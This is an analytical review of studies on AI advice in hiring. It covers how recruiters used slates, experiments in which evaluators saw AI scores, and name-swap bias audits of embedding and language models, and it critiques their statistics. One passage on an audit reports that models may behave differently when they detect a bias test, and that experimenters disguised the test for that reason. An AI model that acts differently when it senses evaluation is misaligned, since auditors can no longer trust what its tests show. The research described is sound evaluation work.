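The strongest case that AI advice can reduce bias comes from Kaya and Bogers. In records from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, they found that recruiters contacted women and men at more equal rates when they used an AI slate than when they skipped it. The recruiters clearly improved on the model's own choices, but whether the slate improved the recruiters' choices is much less certain, because they tended to use it for vacancies where the model's lists were already more even. An experiment with American evaluators gives somewhat better evidence that advice can help, at least when the advice has no gender gap.

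### How the Danish recruiters used the slate

Jobindex's recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people who might suit a vacancy, and usually contact 15 to 25 of them. Since 2023, a model has first shown them a slate of 100 candidates. The model ranks CVs by how well their text matches the text of the vacancy. Jobindex trained it on candidates' past replies to recruiters. Recruiters can take candidates from the slate, search the database themselves, or do both.

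Kaya, who works at Jobindex, and Bogers analysed 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025. Recruiters used the slate for 37,070 of them and skipped it for the other 21,695. For each month, the researchers calculated the CDP ratio of women to men, using every CV online at the time as the pool. They inferred unreported genders from first names, and the trends were the same when they used only reported genders.

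The table shows the average ratios over the 27 months. Recruiters view a CV when its summary appears on their screen, and they then click on some CVs to read more.

| Candidates | Slate skipped | Slate used, all candidates | Slate used, taken from slate | Slate used, found by later search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewed | 0.687 | 0.734 | 0.650 | 0.754 |
| Clicked | 0.693 | 0.783 | 0.743 | 0.792 |
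| Contacted | 0.813 | 0.854 | 0.791 | 0.876 |

If recruiters had contacted the model's top picks for every vacancy, the ratio would have been 0.699. So the hybrid team, at 0.854, came closer to parity than the recruiters alone (0.813) or the model alone.

The gain over the recruiters alone is small. The recruiters contacted about 23 people per vacancy. If the database held equal numbers of women and men, a ratio of 0.813 would mean 10.3 women among the 23, and 0.854 would mean 10.6, or roughly one more woman for every three or four vacancies. The model's top picks would include 9.4 women.

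### Did closer scrutiny make the lists fairer?

In every column of the table, the ratio rises from viewed to clicked to contacted candidates. Kaya and Bogers conclude that lists become fairer as recruiters give the candidates more thought. They suggest that recruiters may be aiming for a diverse list, consciously or not.

However, the contacted candidates differ from the others in suitability as well as in how much attention they received. A keyword search brings up many people who don't fit the vacancy. If more of these people are men, the ratio will rise as recruiters discard them, even if nobody thinks about gender. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to give recruiters more time for some vacancies than for others. Jobindex already tells recruiters to spend less time per vacancy in busy periods, so comparing busy and quiet months would be a start.

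Deliberate balancing would also be difficult, because Jobindex hides names, photos and gender in the search results. Recruiters could still guess a candidate's gender from details such as previous jobs, and might find more clues in the full CV.

The table also allows a check on what the slate changed. Dividing the ratio for contacted candidates by the ratio for viewed candidates cancels out the database and leaves

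share of viewed women contacted / share of viewed men contacted.

Among the candidates whose CVs they viewed, recruiters were somewhat more likely to contact women than men, by a ratio of about 1.18 when they skipped the slate and 1.16 when they used it. The advantage of using the slate was already present in the CVs they viewed, where the ratio was 0.734 with the slate and 0.687 without it. If the slate helped, it probably did so by changing what recruiters searched for afterwards, since it did not make their choices among the CVs on the screen more favourable to women. Kaya and Bogers also think the slate influenced later searches, but they could not determine how.

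### Recruiters chose when to use the slate

Recruiters decided whether to use the slate for each vacancy, often based on the vacancy's industry and how difficult it seemed, so differences between vacancies could explain the higher ratio. Comparing the model's lists can show whether the vacancies where recruiters used the slate differed from those where they didn't.

The model made a slate for every vacancy, whether or not the recruiter used it, and the recruiter's choice could not change who was on it. Kaya and Bogers report the ratios for all vacancies together and for those where recruiters used the slate. These figures allow a rough estimate of the ratios where recruiters skipped it.

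| Candidates | Slate used | Slate skipped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's 100 recommendations | 0.659 | about 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Model's top picks | 0.710 | about 0.68 | 0.03 |
| Contacted by recruiters | 0.854 | 0.813 | 0.04 |

The model's lists differed between the two kinds of vacancy by about as much as the recruiters' lists did, so the choice of vacancies could explain the whole advantage of using the slate. This calculation is rough because it weights the averages by the number of vacancies rather than month by month, and because a different mix of vacancies may not affect recruiters and the model equally. But there is little reason to credit the slate with the improvement.

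The paper also overstates the improvement. It gives the difference between using and skipping the slate as 0.063, but the averages of 0.854 and 0.813 differ by only 0.041. The difference of 0.063 is between 0.813 and 0.876, the ratio for candidates found by later search. The paper reports that comparison too, so the number may have been repeated by mistake. It is unclear whether the p-value of less than 0.05 for using the slate belongs to the right difference. If the margins in the paper's table are standard errors, a difference of 0.041 has a p-value of about 0.06 when the months are treated as unrelated. Kaya and Bogers compared results from the same months, which would probably lower the p-value.

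The high ratio for later searches is weaker evidence than it looks, even apart from the choice of vacancies. Suppose a recruiter would have contacted the same 23 people with or without the slate. If those on the slate include relatively more men, those left for the later search must include relatively more women. The later search would then look fairer than the full list even though the slate had changed nothing, so the full list is the better basis for comparison.

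Kaya and Bogers also found that the ratios for vacancies where recruiters used the slate rose over the 27 months. They suggest that recruiters learned the slate's strengths and weaknesses. But the ratio for the model's recommendations rose in these vacancies too, and recruiters' learning cannot explain that because Jobindex did not retrain the model during the study. A change in the database or in the kinds of vacancies could explain both increases.

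Jobindex could settle most of this by showing the slate for a random half of its vacancies.

### What the database hides

Because the pool is the whole database, a ratio below 1 may also reflect who is qualified for the vacancies. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of AI recruitment systems, Zhao and Wei (2026) warn that records of recruiters' behaviour reflect a mix of who was visible, whom recruiters preferred and who was qualified.

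For a closer comparison, Kaya and Bogers compared contacted candidates with CVs in the same job category. Women were still underrepresented in 74 of the 87 categories. The ratio was 0.59 for electricians and 0.66 for plumbing and sheet metal work. It was also below 1 in some fields where most of the CVs are women's, such as childcare (0.73) and nursing and midwifery (0.87). In executive management, where three quarters of the CVs belong to men, it was 1.39.

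The categories are still broad, and software assigns CVs to them, so a category can include people who would not suit a particular vacancy. Kaya and Bogers also did not split these results by whether recruiters used the slate. Splitting them this way would remove much of the problem with the choice of vacancies, because it would compare electricians only with other electricians.

Jobindex does not learn whom employers hire, either. Contacting more women helps them only if some get the jobs. *Sourcing algorithms* (2024) warns that algorithms for finding candidates could reduce the diversity of hires while making the selection figures look good.

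### Advice that corrects a misleading score

Advice could reduce bias by correcting for something that people overlook. Suppose a timed test gives native speakers 5 extra points, although the job does not require fluency. A native speaker who scores 82 is then a weaker candidate than a non-native speaker who scores 80, because

corrected score = test score − points due to the irrelevant attribute,

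which is 77 for the native speaker and 80 for the other candidate.

In *Algorithms in selection decisions*, Rabinovitch, Budescu and Bereby Meyer (2024) gave 1,077 participants selection tasks with this kind of distortion across five online studies. Participants did not make the correction on their own, but those who received advice from an algorithm or a human adviser made better decisions. Most said they preferred human advisers, but they relied on both about equally, except when they had to choose between the two.

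This supports the view that advice can offset a bias in the information people use. Human advice helped too, so the result does not favour AI in particular. An adviser can only correct for an attribute it has information about, so a model that did not use gender or nationality, like the "fair" AI in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment, could not correct for a test that understated women's or foreigners' ability.

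### When evaluators see an AI score

In *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024) tested AI advice on people who judged real applicants. They advertised a web developer job in the United States and had applicants answer five interview questions in writing. A commercial AI tool scored each applicant from 0 to 100. On average, women scored 32 and men 30, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

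The researchers then recruited about 500 technology workers, most with hiring experience. Each evaluator read the answers and short profiles of two women and two men and rated how well each applicant would perform in the job. The ratings helped decide which applicants would move on. The researchers randomly assigned evaluators to see the applicants' first names only, both the names and the AI scores, or neither.

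Evaluators who saw only the names rated women 2.9 points lower than men (p = 0.03). Those who also saw the AI scores rated women 1.1 points lower (p = 0.61), and those who saw no names rated women and men almost the same. Avery and colleagues conclude that the AI scores closed the gap.

A gap that stops being significant has not necessarily changed, as with Peng and colleagues' neural network. Avery and colleagues compared the two gaps in average ratings directly and found no significant difference between them (p = 0.22). The evidence of a change is stronger for the highest ratings, which matter most for a shortlist. At the 90th percentile, the AI scores moved the gap by 6.6 points in women's favour (p = 0.02). However, this was one of four such comparisons, and those at the median and the 75th percentile showed no clear change.

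The AI tool gave low scores, averaging about 31, and evaluators who saw them lowered their own average rating from 73 to 56. They did not copy the scores, however, as only 8 percent of their ratings were within 5 points of the AI score. They seem to have treated it as one piece of evidence among several.

The AI scores apparently had the most effect on evaluators with the strongest preconceptions. About 40 percent of evaluators said that men are better at web development than women. These evaluators rated women 5.6 points lower than men without the AI scores and 0.6 points lower with them. Among the other evaluators, the gap was small with or without the scores. Selective adherence would predict the opposite, because people who think men are better should be the most likely to dismiss scores that rate women as equal to men. But Avery and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance, and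 they asked evaluators about their beliefs after the ratings, so the AI scores may have affected who admitted to thinking that men are better.

This is more direct evidence than the Danish records, because the researchers randomly chose who saw the advice. But the task differed from choosing from a slate, because evaluators rated each applicant separately and could rate all four highly.

The result also depends on the tool, whose scores had no gender gap. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, participants saw biased advice and their choices mostly reflected that bias. Avery and colleagues estimate that a tool would have to be substantially biased against women to leave fewer women among the top applicants than a process without AI. That estimate assumes that evaluators would give a biased tool's scores as much weight as they gave this tool's, and it includes AI's effect on who applies as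 well as on who gets a high rating.

An employer who only wants to remove the gap in ratings may not need AI, since hiding the names worked at least as well in this experiment.

### A fair list in a Swedish food chain

People may still make biased choices when an algorithm's output is even-handed. *After the algorithms* (Bursell and Roumbanis, 2024) reports a study of recruitment at one of Sweden's largest food retailers, mostly for checkout and warehouse jobs. Bursell describes the findings in Nordic Labour Journal's *AI in recruitment*.

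Applicants filled in a questionnaire about the job's requirements and took a personality test, and some also took a problem-solving test. An algorithm calculated how well they met the requirements and produced a list of qualified candidates for the hiring managers. People with non-European-sounding names appeared on the list in proportion to their numbers, and their test results were no worse than other people's. But the managers dropped a disproportionate number of them. The managers invited women to interviews in proportion to their share of the list.

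Recruiters who controlled the whole process ended up with a more diverse group than those who worked from the algorithm's list. So applicants with non-European-sounding names fared worse when recruiters worked from the algorithm's list than when either recruiters or the algorithm chose alone. The Danish records show the reverse for women.

Bursell says the quantitative study could not identify the reason. She thinks recruiters may create diversity in their own way when they run the whole process, even if they don't always pick the people with the best results. A list compiled by someone else might leave them less room to do this. The difference could also come from the applicants, since the online tests may have deterred or screened out different people than the traditional process did.

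Fernandez Cruz (2024) describes another way recruiters can undo the effect of an algorithm's advice. Recruiters departed from AI recommendations that clashed with what they saw as their own expertise. They justified this by citing things the software could not judge, such as visual cues in the application and whether someone would fit the company's culture. Stereotypes about names and backgrounds can easily influence such judgements.

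The Swedish algorithm chose which candidates to list but did not advise managers on which of them to pick. The study is therefore a better test of what managers do with a fair slate than of how they respond to recommendations. It still shows that employers who audit only the software can miss bias in managers' choices. An audit of this algorithm for ethnic bias would have found nothing wrong, yet applicants with non-European-sounding names would still have missed out on interviews.

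### Randomised trials with recruiters

Several recent field experiments involve real recruiters and real vacancies, but they mostly measure something other than whether advice reduces bias.

Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters made the hiring decisions in both groups. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12 percent more likely to receive a job offer. Jabarian told the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business that applicants reported half as much gender discrimination after an AI interview. These reports do not show whether recruiters offered jobs to women and men at equal rates. The AI gathered information for recruiters but did not recommend anyone.

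In *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool independently scored the same 1,019 interviews for technology jobs. The share of women was over 10 percentage points higher on shortlists based on the AI's scores than on shortlists based on the recruiters' scores, and the share of people from underrepresented racial minorities was over 7 points higher. Recruiters who saw the AI's scores and gave them some weight would presumably have shortlisted more people from both groups, but the experiment did not test this.

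The interviews that produce such scores can also change who remains on the slate. In that experiment, applicants had to record their answers online without an interviewer, which cut the share who continued with their application by about half compared with applicants who had no interview. Women were 5.1 points less likely than men to complete the interview. In the 2024 web developer experiment, by contrast, women became more likely to complete a written interview when they read that AI would evaluate it, and men became less likely. Whether AI brings more women onto the slate may therefore depend on whether it changes only who judges the answers or also how applicants give them.

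Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, come closest to the right test, because they randomised whether recruiters saw the AI's assessment. They worked with micro1, a recruitment platform that employs two of the four researchers. In the study, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed a 30- to 40-minute interview with an AI, which rated their skills and gave them an overall score. The researchers randomly divided the applicants into two groups. Recruiters for both groups saw each applicant's résumé and a résumé score, but only recruiters for one group also saw the AI's report. Hiring managers then interviewed everyone on the shortlists without knowing which group each candidate came from.

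When recruiters shortlisted applicants with the AI report, 46 percent of those applicants passed the final interview, compared with 29 percent of those shortlisted without it. Only 140 people reached this stage, so the true difference could be between about 1 and 34 percentage points. The recruiters evidently used the report, because they chose people with weaker résumé scores and stronger skill ratings. If only a few recruiters took part, differences in their ability could also explain some of the gain.

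In a second experiment, with 34,493 applicants for a junior engineering job, Aka and colleagues made the AI interview part of the normal hiring process. Shortlisted applicants from this process passed the final interview 20 percentage points more often than those from the usual process, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.15). Only a quarter of the applicants invited to the AI interview completed it, and women were slightly more likely than men to drop out.

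Recruiters can choose stronger candidates without choosing women and men more evenly. An informative report could reduce bias by leaving less to guesswork, or increase it if the AI underrates one group's skills. Aka and colleagues inferred applicants' gender from their names, but do not say how many women made the shortlist with and without the AI report. That comparison would be easy to make, but with about 70 people on each side of it and women making up about a fifth of the applicants, the share of women would have to differ by about 13 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance.

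## Which groups current models favour

If recruiters tend to follow AI advice, its effect on applicants depends on which groups the model favours. Given otherwise identical résumés, most recent language models either show no clear preference or slightly favour Black-associated and female names. An earlier audit of embedding models found a strong preference for White-associated names, but that preference mostly reversed when the researchers chose the names differently.

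### Swapping the names

To audit a model, researchers give it copies of the same résumé with different names. For a model that answers yes or no, they count the pairs in which only one copy gets a yes:

gap = (pairs with a yes only for the Black name − pairs with a yes only for the White name) / all pairs.

In the June 2026 audit by Gao and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo recommended only the White-named copy in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only the Black-named copy in 443. Overall, it recommended Black-named copies 2.1 percentage points less often than White-named ones. In the other 94 percent of pairs, the name made no difference.

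For models that rank candidates, researchers compare each group's share of the top places with its share of the pool.

### Embedding models

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) audited three embedding models, which rank résumés by how similar their text is to a job description. The study combined 554 publicly available résumés with 80 first names associated with Black or White women or men, and ranked these résumés against 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. This gave 27 tests, one for each pairing of model and occupation.

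The models significantly favoured White-associated names in 85.1 percent of tests and Black-associated names in 8.6 percent. They favoured White men over Black men in all 27 tests comparing the two groups.

These percentages are shares of tests, not of candidates. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025), the researchers' summary for the Brookings Institution, wrongly gives Black men's selection rate against White men as 0 percent. The models favoured Black men over White men in none of the tests, but they could still have selected some Black men. When Wilson, Sim and colleagues later used the same three models to set their "moderate" advice, Black men got about 17 percent of the top places in the comparison with White men.

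The gender results are hard to reconcile. With the races combined, the models favoured men in 51.9 percent of tests and women in 11.1 percent. But within each race they favoured women more often than men, by 66.7 percent to 14.8 among Black names and by 25.9 percent to 18.5 among White names.

The race result depends on how common the names are. Wilson and Caliskan chose White names that appear about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in a large collection of text, to reflect the relative sizes of the two populations in the United States. When they used White names about as common as the Black ones, the models favoured Black names in 51.9 percent of tests and White names in 22.2 percent. Much of the preference for White names may therefore be a preference for common names. Applicants with uncommon names are at a disadvantage under either explanation, but an auditor testing whether a model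 responds to race itself could reach opposite conclusions from the two sets of White names.

### Fourteen language models

Gao and colleagues prompted language models to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to one candidate at a time, using about 6,000 real adverts for entry-level jobs. The table shows the gaps in percentage points, roughly in order of the models' release. A negative value means the model favoured White or male names, and an asterisk marks a gap whose 95 percent confidence interval excludes zero.

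| Model | Yes answers, race test | Black − White | Women − men |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | −2.12* | −1.92* |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | 0.35 | 5.80* |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 0.61* | 1.85* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 3.01* | 0.84* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 0.70* | 0.41* |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 0.16 | 0.53* |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | 0.37* | 0.03 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | 0.16 | 0.68* |
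| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | 1.04* | 2.12* |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | 0.40* | – |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | 1.04* | 0.63* |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | 0.14 | −0.11 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | 0.67* | 0.18* |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | 1.60* | 0.67* |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model that significantly favoured White names and the only one that significantly favoured men. Nine of the other 13 models favoured Black names, although the results for Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast would not be significant after correcting for the testing of 14 models.

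Most of the gaps are small. The main exception is Claude 3 Haiku, which recommended roughly 22 percent of the men and 28 percent of the women, a ratio of about 0.8. The result for GPT-oss-120b may be unreliable because the model answered yes to 13 percent of candidates in the race test and 45 percent in the gender test, although the prompt was the same.

Gao and colleagues think the reversal may come from changes in post-training, when developers adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned from large amounts of text. This is plausible, but the audit included only one model from 2023, so it can't show that models from that year generally favoured White names or that post-training caused the reversal.

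### Why the audits disagree

Post-training could also explain why embedding models and language models favour different groups. The three embedding models all derive from Mistral-7B, and their developers trained them further to match related texts. Developers of chat models train them to respond to people and often try to reduce biased answers, so an embedding model may keep more of the associations it learned from its original training text.

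Another possible reason is that a ranking, like a slate with a fixed number of places, can expose a slight preference between close candidates. With yes-or-no answers, the same preference affects only the few candidates near the cutoff.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the form of the decision changes which group a model favours. Five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated applications for jobs, loans and urgent medical care, accepted or rejected them, and ranked them in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant gap after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, the acceptance rate was 0.2 percentage points lower for Black names than for White ones, a difference well within chance.

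The models always gave a tie when they ranked four copies of the same application. The experimenters therefore also mixed applications of different quality so that no single request looked like a test of bias, since models may behave differently when they detect one. When asked afterwards what a request was for, the models described 89 percent of the groups of identical applications as a test of fairness or bias, but only 2 percent of the mixed groups. They still showed no clear racial preference in the mixed groups. Being first on the list improved an application's rank by 0.11 of a place, about twice the largest effect of race or gender, although this difference could be due to chance.

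A recruiter with four places may have to choose between equally qualified candidates rather than declare a tie. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) made nine models do this in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*. Overall, the models chose White men least often, but GPT-5 chose Black women, Black men, White women and White men at nearly equal rates. The differences also varied by job, and they shrank or reversed for a business development role that required German.

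Forcing a choice can bring out a preference, but these models didn't show the preference for White men seen in the embedding models. That difference seems more likely to come from the type of model, its training or the choice of names than from ranking alone. Testing both types of model on the same résumés and names would help to separate these explanations.

Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, also found that White men's names scored lowest wherever their hiring tests detected a consistent difference between groups. The effect was at most about a third of the standard deviation of the noise between repeated runs. They also point out that an auditor can mistake noise for bias by comparing the spread between six groups' scores with the difference between two runs. Even if the model has no bias, the spread will be about 2.25 times as large on average, because six random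 numbers tend to be further apart than two. Morla and colleagues made this mistake in an earlier draft.

Not every audit of language models finds that they favour women and minorities. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews several audits, including one in which models' hiring emails favoured White over Hispanic applicants, though results varied by prompt. Which group a model favours can also depend on the question it is asked. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models were more likely to hire women and rated them as more qualified than men with the same résumé, but recommended lower pay for them. An employer who uses one model both to shortlist people and to suggest salaries could therefore favour women when shortlisting but offer them less pay.

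Instructions to avoid bias may not prevent it. Morla and colleagues cite an experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which such instructions reduced hiring disparities when the prompt contained little detail, but not when it included realistic information about the job and employer.

### Do models pick the better candidate?

A small preference between equally qualified candidates matters less if candidates' qualifications differ and the model reliably picks the better one. Castleman and colleagues tested this with pairs of résumés in which one candidate had up to three more relevant qualifications than the other. The models could choose either candidate or abstain.

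When the better candidate had one extra qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 picked that candidate in 87 percent of pairs written by one AI model and 93 percent of those written by another. GPT-4o-mini did so in 50 and 59 percent. With three extra qualifications, the figures rose to 99 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and to 86 and 97 percent for GPT-4o-mini. Most models' errors were abstentions rather than choices of the weaker candidate. Accuracy averaged about 9 percentage points lower on real résumés from an online forum.

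When one candidate was better qualified, the models overrated candidates of different races and genders at similar rates. They treated groups unequally mainly when candidates were equally qualified. For example, when awards or memberships indicated candidates' race and gender, the models wrongly preferred White men in 14 percent of equal pairs and the other groups in 24 percent on average.

### The wording of the job advert

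A model's bias can also vary between job adverts. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* had six small models rate how well a job suited a candidate, from 1 to 10. The candidates had the same qualifications, and the prompt stated their gender or race directly.

For adverts with words such as "competitive" and "decisive", women scored 6.72 and men 6.85. For adverts with words such as "collaborative" and "supportive", women scored 7.53 and men 7.11. The paper reports a significant change for women and none for men, but this does not establish that the two changes differed. The adverts also had different job titles, such as sales strategist and patient care coordinator, but women's scores still changed significantly when the models saw only the descriptions.

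For race, the experimenters compared adverts that welcomed applicants from underrepresented groups with adverts for the same jobs that asked for things like a "seamless cultural fit".

| Advert | White | Black | Asian | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | 7.16 | 8.45 | 8.26 | 8.38 |
| Cultural fit | 6.16 | 6.25 | 6.69 | 6.41 |

The wording that demanded cultural fit lowered non-White candidates' scores more than White candidates' scores, which the paper describes as a penalty for non-White candidates. White candidates still had the lowest average score with either wording, so the other groups lost most of their advantage but stayed ahead.

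An employer who audits a model with one set of adverts may therefore get a different result for the next vacancy. But these models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may react less to wording. Stating race outright may also have a stronger effect than implying it through a name.

### One vendor's tool across 156 employers

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied real applicants, unlike name-swap audits, which use invented ones. It used records from pymetrics, a company whose software assesses applicants by how they play online games. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to recognise people who played like the employer's current staff in the same role. The records cover about 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers from 2018 to 2022.

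Bommasani and colleagues, most of whom work at Stanford University, applied the four-fifths rule, which American regulators use to identify disparities worth investigating:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group.

The rule flags a ratio below 0.8 if the difference is statistically significant. A flagged ratio does not prove that an employer broke the law, since the employer may be able to show that the selection method serves a business need. The rule's future is uncertain because a 2025 executive order by President Trump calls into question the legal theory behind it.

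Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3 percent of White applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But the guidelines apply to each job separately. After a correction for the number of tests, the software's recommendations failed the test for Black applicants in 10.6 percent of positions with enough data, for Asian applicants in 5.3 percent, and for Hispanic and White applicants in less than 1 percent each.

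Combining results across positions can hide disparities because those in opposite directions cancel out. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' summary for the public, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose a tool recommends 80 percent of Black applicants and 60 percent of White applicants for a warehouse job, but 30 percent of Black applicants and 50 percent of White applicants for a finance job. If each group's applications are split equally between the two jobs, the combined rate is 55 percent for both groups, even though the Black rate for the finance job is only 0.6 times the White rate.

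In the paper, 26 percent of Black applicants' applications went to positions with a disparity against them, and 31 percent of Black applicants sent at least one such application. The summary gives the 26 percent as a share of applicants rather than applications. The study can't establish the summary's conclusion that the tools increase racial bias, because nobody knows whom the employers would have chosen from the same applicants without the software.

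### Two measures that can disagree

A disparity among real applicants is a different measure from a name-swap gap. The pymetrics models use only how people play the games, so a name-swap audit would find no bias, even in positions that fail the four-fifths rule.

When a tool reads names, the disparity in its recommendations comes partly from the names and partly from other differences between the groups' applications. Suppose it recommends 60 percent of White applicants and 45 percent of Black applicants, but would recommend 47 percent of the Black applicants if they had White names. The names then account for 2 of the 15 percentage points, and the other differences account for 13.

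Those 13 points may reflect how well people would do the job, or an irrelevant measure that puts one group at a disadvantage. Bommasani and colleagues couldn't tell which applied to the games, because they had no independent measure of applicants' ability. Kaya and Bogers's Danish records also lack one. A model that favours Black names could still recommend fewer Black applicants if it also relies on, say, unbroken employment and they have had fewer chances to stay in work.

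### From the model's bias to the team's

Participants in Wilson, Sim and colleagues' experiment followed simulated biased advice whichever race it favoured, so such advice could widen an existing disparity or reverse it. Kline and colleagues found that large American companies contacted Black applicants 2.1 percentage points less often than White ones. As a rough illustration, if recruiters started with that gap and advice moved them halfway to the model's gap, GPT-3.5-turbo would leave the disparity almost unchanged. GLM-5.1 would reduce it to about 0.3 points, and Llama-3.1-8B would turn it into a gap of about 0.5 points in favour of Black applicants. A model that favoured White names more strongly than the recruiters did would widen the original disparity.

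The effect of advice that slightly favours women could vary by occupation. It might offset a preference for men in engineering but widen employers' existing preference for women in nursing.

The Swedish food chain's experience suggests that an audit of the model alone can't predict a hybrid team's final choices. Bommasani and colleagues, for example, had no data on how hiring managers used the recommendations. The model may also change after the audit. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) points out that outsiders who see only a model's outputs can't tell whether its provider has replaced it with another model under the same name.

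New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. But according to Wilson and Caliskan, the law exempts companies from disclosure if they use AI alongside human decision-makers, and companies judge for themselves whether they qualify. The exemption makes sense only if those decision-makers correct the model's bias.

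## Why people follow some advice and correct other advice

In the 2022 experiment by Peng and colleagues, participants accepted more of the bag-of-words model's mistakes than of the neural network's. The screen looked the same with either model and didn't explain the advice, so the difference must come from the recommendations themselves. Peng and colleagues think the simpler model is easier to understand, but they didn't test this, and experiments that show people how a model works mostly count against it.

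The table shows how often participants followed a wrong recommendation, either by choosing someone the model had wrongly picked or by leaving out someone it had wrongly rejected.

| Task | Random picker | Network | Bag-of-words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Paralegal | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Physician | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Surgeon | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Professor | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
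| Teacher | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

The bag-of-words figures are significantly higher than the random ones in all six tasks (p < 0.01). The network's figures are significantly higher only for surgeons.

Participants also accepted more of the bag-of-words model's correct advice. In the surgeon task, the model was right about 82 percent of the biographies and the team about 74 percent. If r is the share of correct recommendations that people followed, then

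0.74 = 0.82 × r + 0.18 × (1 − 0.81),

which gives an r of about 0.86. Averaged over the six tasks, people followed about 81 percent of the model's correct recommendations and 76 percent of its wrong ones. For the network, the averages are about 71 and 62 percent. So people trusted one model more than the other across the board, and they were not good at telling either model's mistakes from its correct advice.

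### What people would have chosen anyway

People can make the same choice as a model without following its advice, so Peng and colleagues compared each model's recommendations with the choices of people who saw no advice. Those choices matched the network's recommendations on 51 to 60 percent of biographies and the bag-of-words model's on 53 to 61 percent, which was not a significant difference.

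That check covers all the biographies, and the models were right about most of them. The puzzle is about the ones they got wrong. Fortunately, the published figures are enough to work out the agreement on those. If a model's accuracy is t, unaided people's accuracy is h, and their choices match on a share m of biographies, then unaided people share the model's mistakes at a rate of

1/2 + (m − h) / (2 × (1 − t)).

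| Task | Network's mistakes shared by unaided people | Bag-of-words mistakes shared by unaided people |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Paralegal | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Physician | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Surgeon | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Professor | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Teacher | 0.50 | 0.48 |

Rounding in the published figures could shift these estimates by about 0.02, and chance could shift them by more. Still, the averages are almost the same, at 0.45 for the network and 0.46 for the bag-of-words model. Seeing the advice raised acceptance of mistakes by about 17 percentage points for the network, 19 for the random picker, and 30 for the bag-of-words model. The network's mistakes were thus about as persuasive as random ones, and the bag-of-words model's were much more persuasive.

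### Is the simpler model easier to understand?

Peng and colleagues suggest that participants could form an idea of how the bag-of-words model worked, because it only adds up word weights, and so trusted it more than the network, whose advice made less sense to them.

Nobody asked participants whether they understood the advice or could predict the next recommendation. Each participant judged one slate with one model, so they saw only eight recommendations and got no feedback on whether they were right. This gave them very little evidence for working out how the model used words.

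Peng and colleagues cite *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), but it gives their explanation limited support. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some saw the model's formula, which used either two or eight features of the apartment.

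People who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing what their model would predict, so they understood it better. But they did not follow it significantly more closely than other participants followed theirs.

One result does resemble the puzzle. The model priced two apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms far too high, and people who saw its formula corrected these prices less than people who didn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra detail distracted them from the odd layout. When the screen included a note about the layout, the difference essentially disappeared. Peng and colleagues' participants saw no formula, so they can't have been distracted in the same way.

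### Are its mistakes more plausible?

The bag-of-words model and the network also made mistakes about different people. A bag-of-words model may take a physician for a surgeon because the biography mentions surgery several times. A person who skims the biography will see the same words and may find the recommendation reasonable. The network's mistakes may depend on combinations of words that no reader would notice, so they could look arbitrary.

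This explanation seems incomplete, because it implies that people without advice should share more of the bag-of-words model's mistakes than of the network's, and the estimates above suggest that they don't. In the surgeon task, where the puzzle is most striking, they seem to have shared slightly fewer.

The words in a biography could still matter once people have a recommendation to justify. Someone who can't decide about a biography might see that the AI picked it, look for a reason, and find the word "surgical". This seems more likely to me than people having understood the model after one slate, but nobody has tested it.

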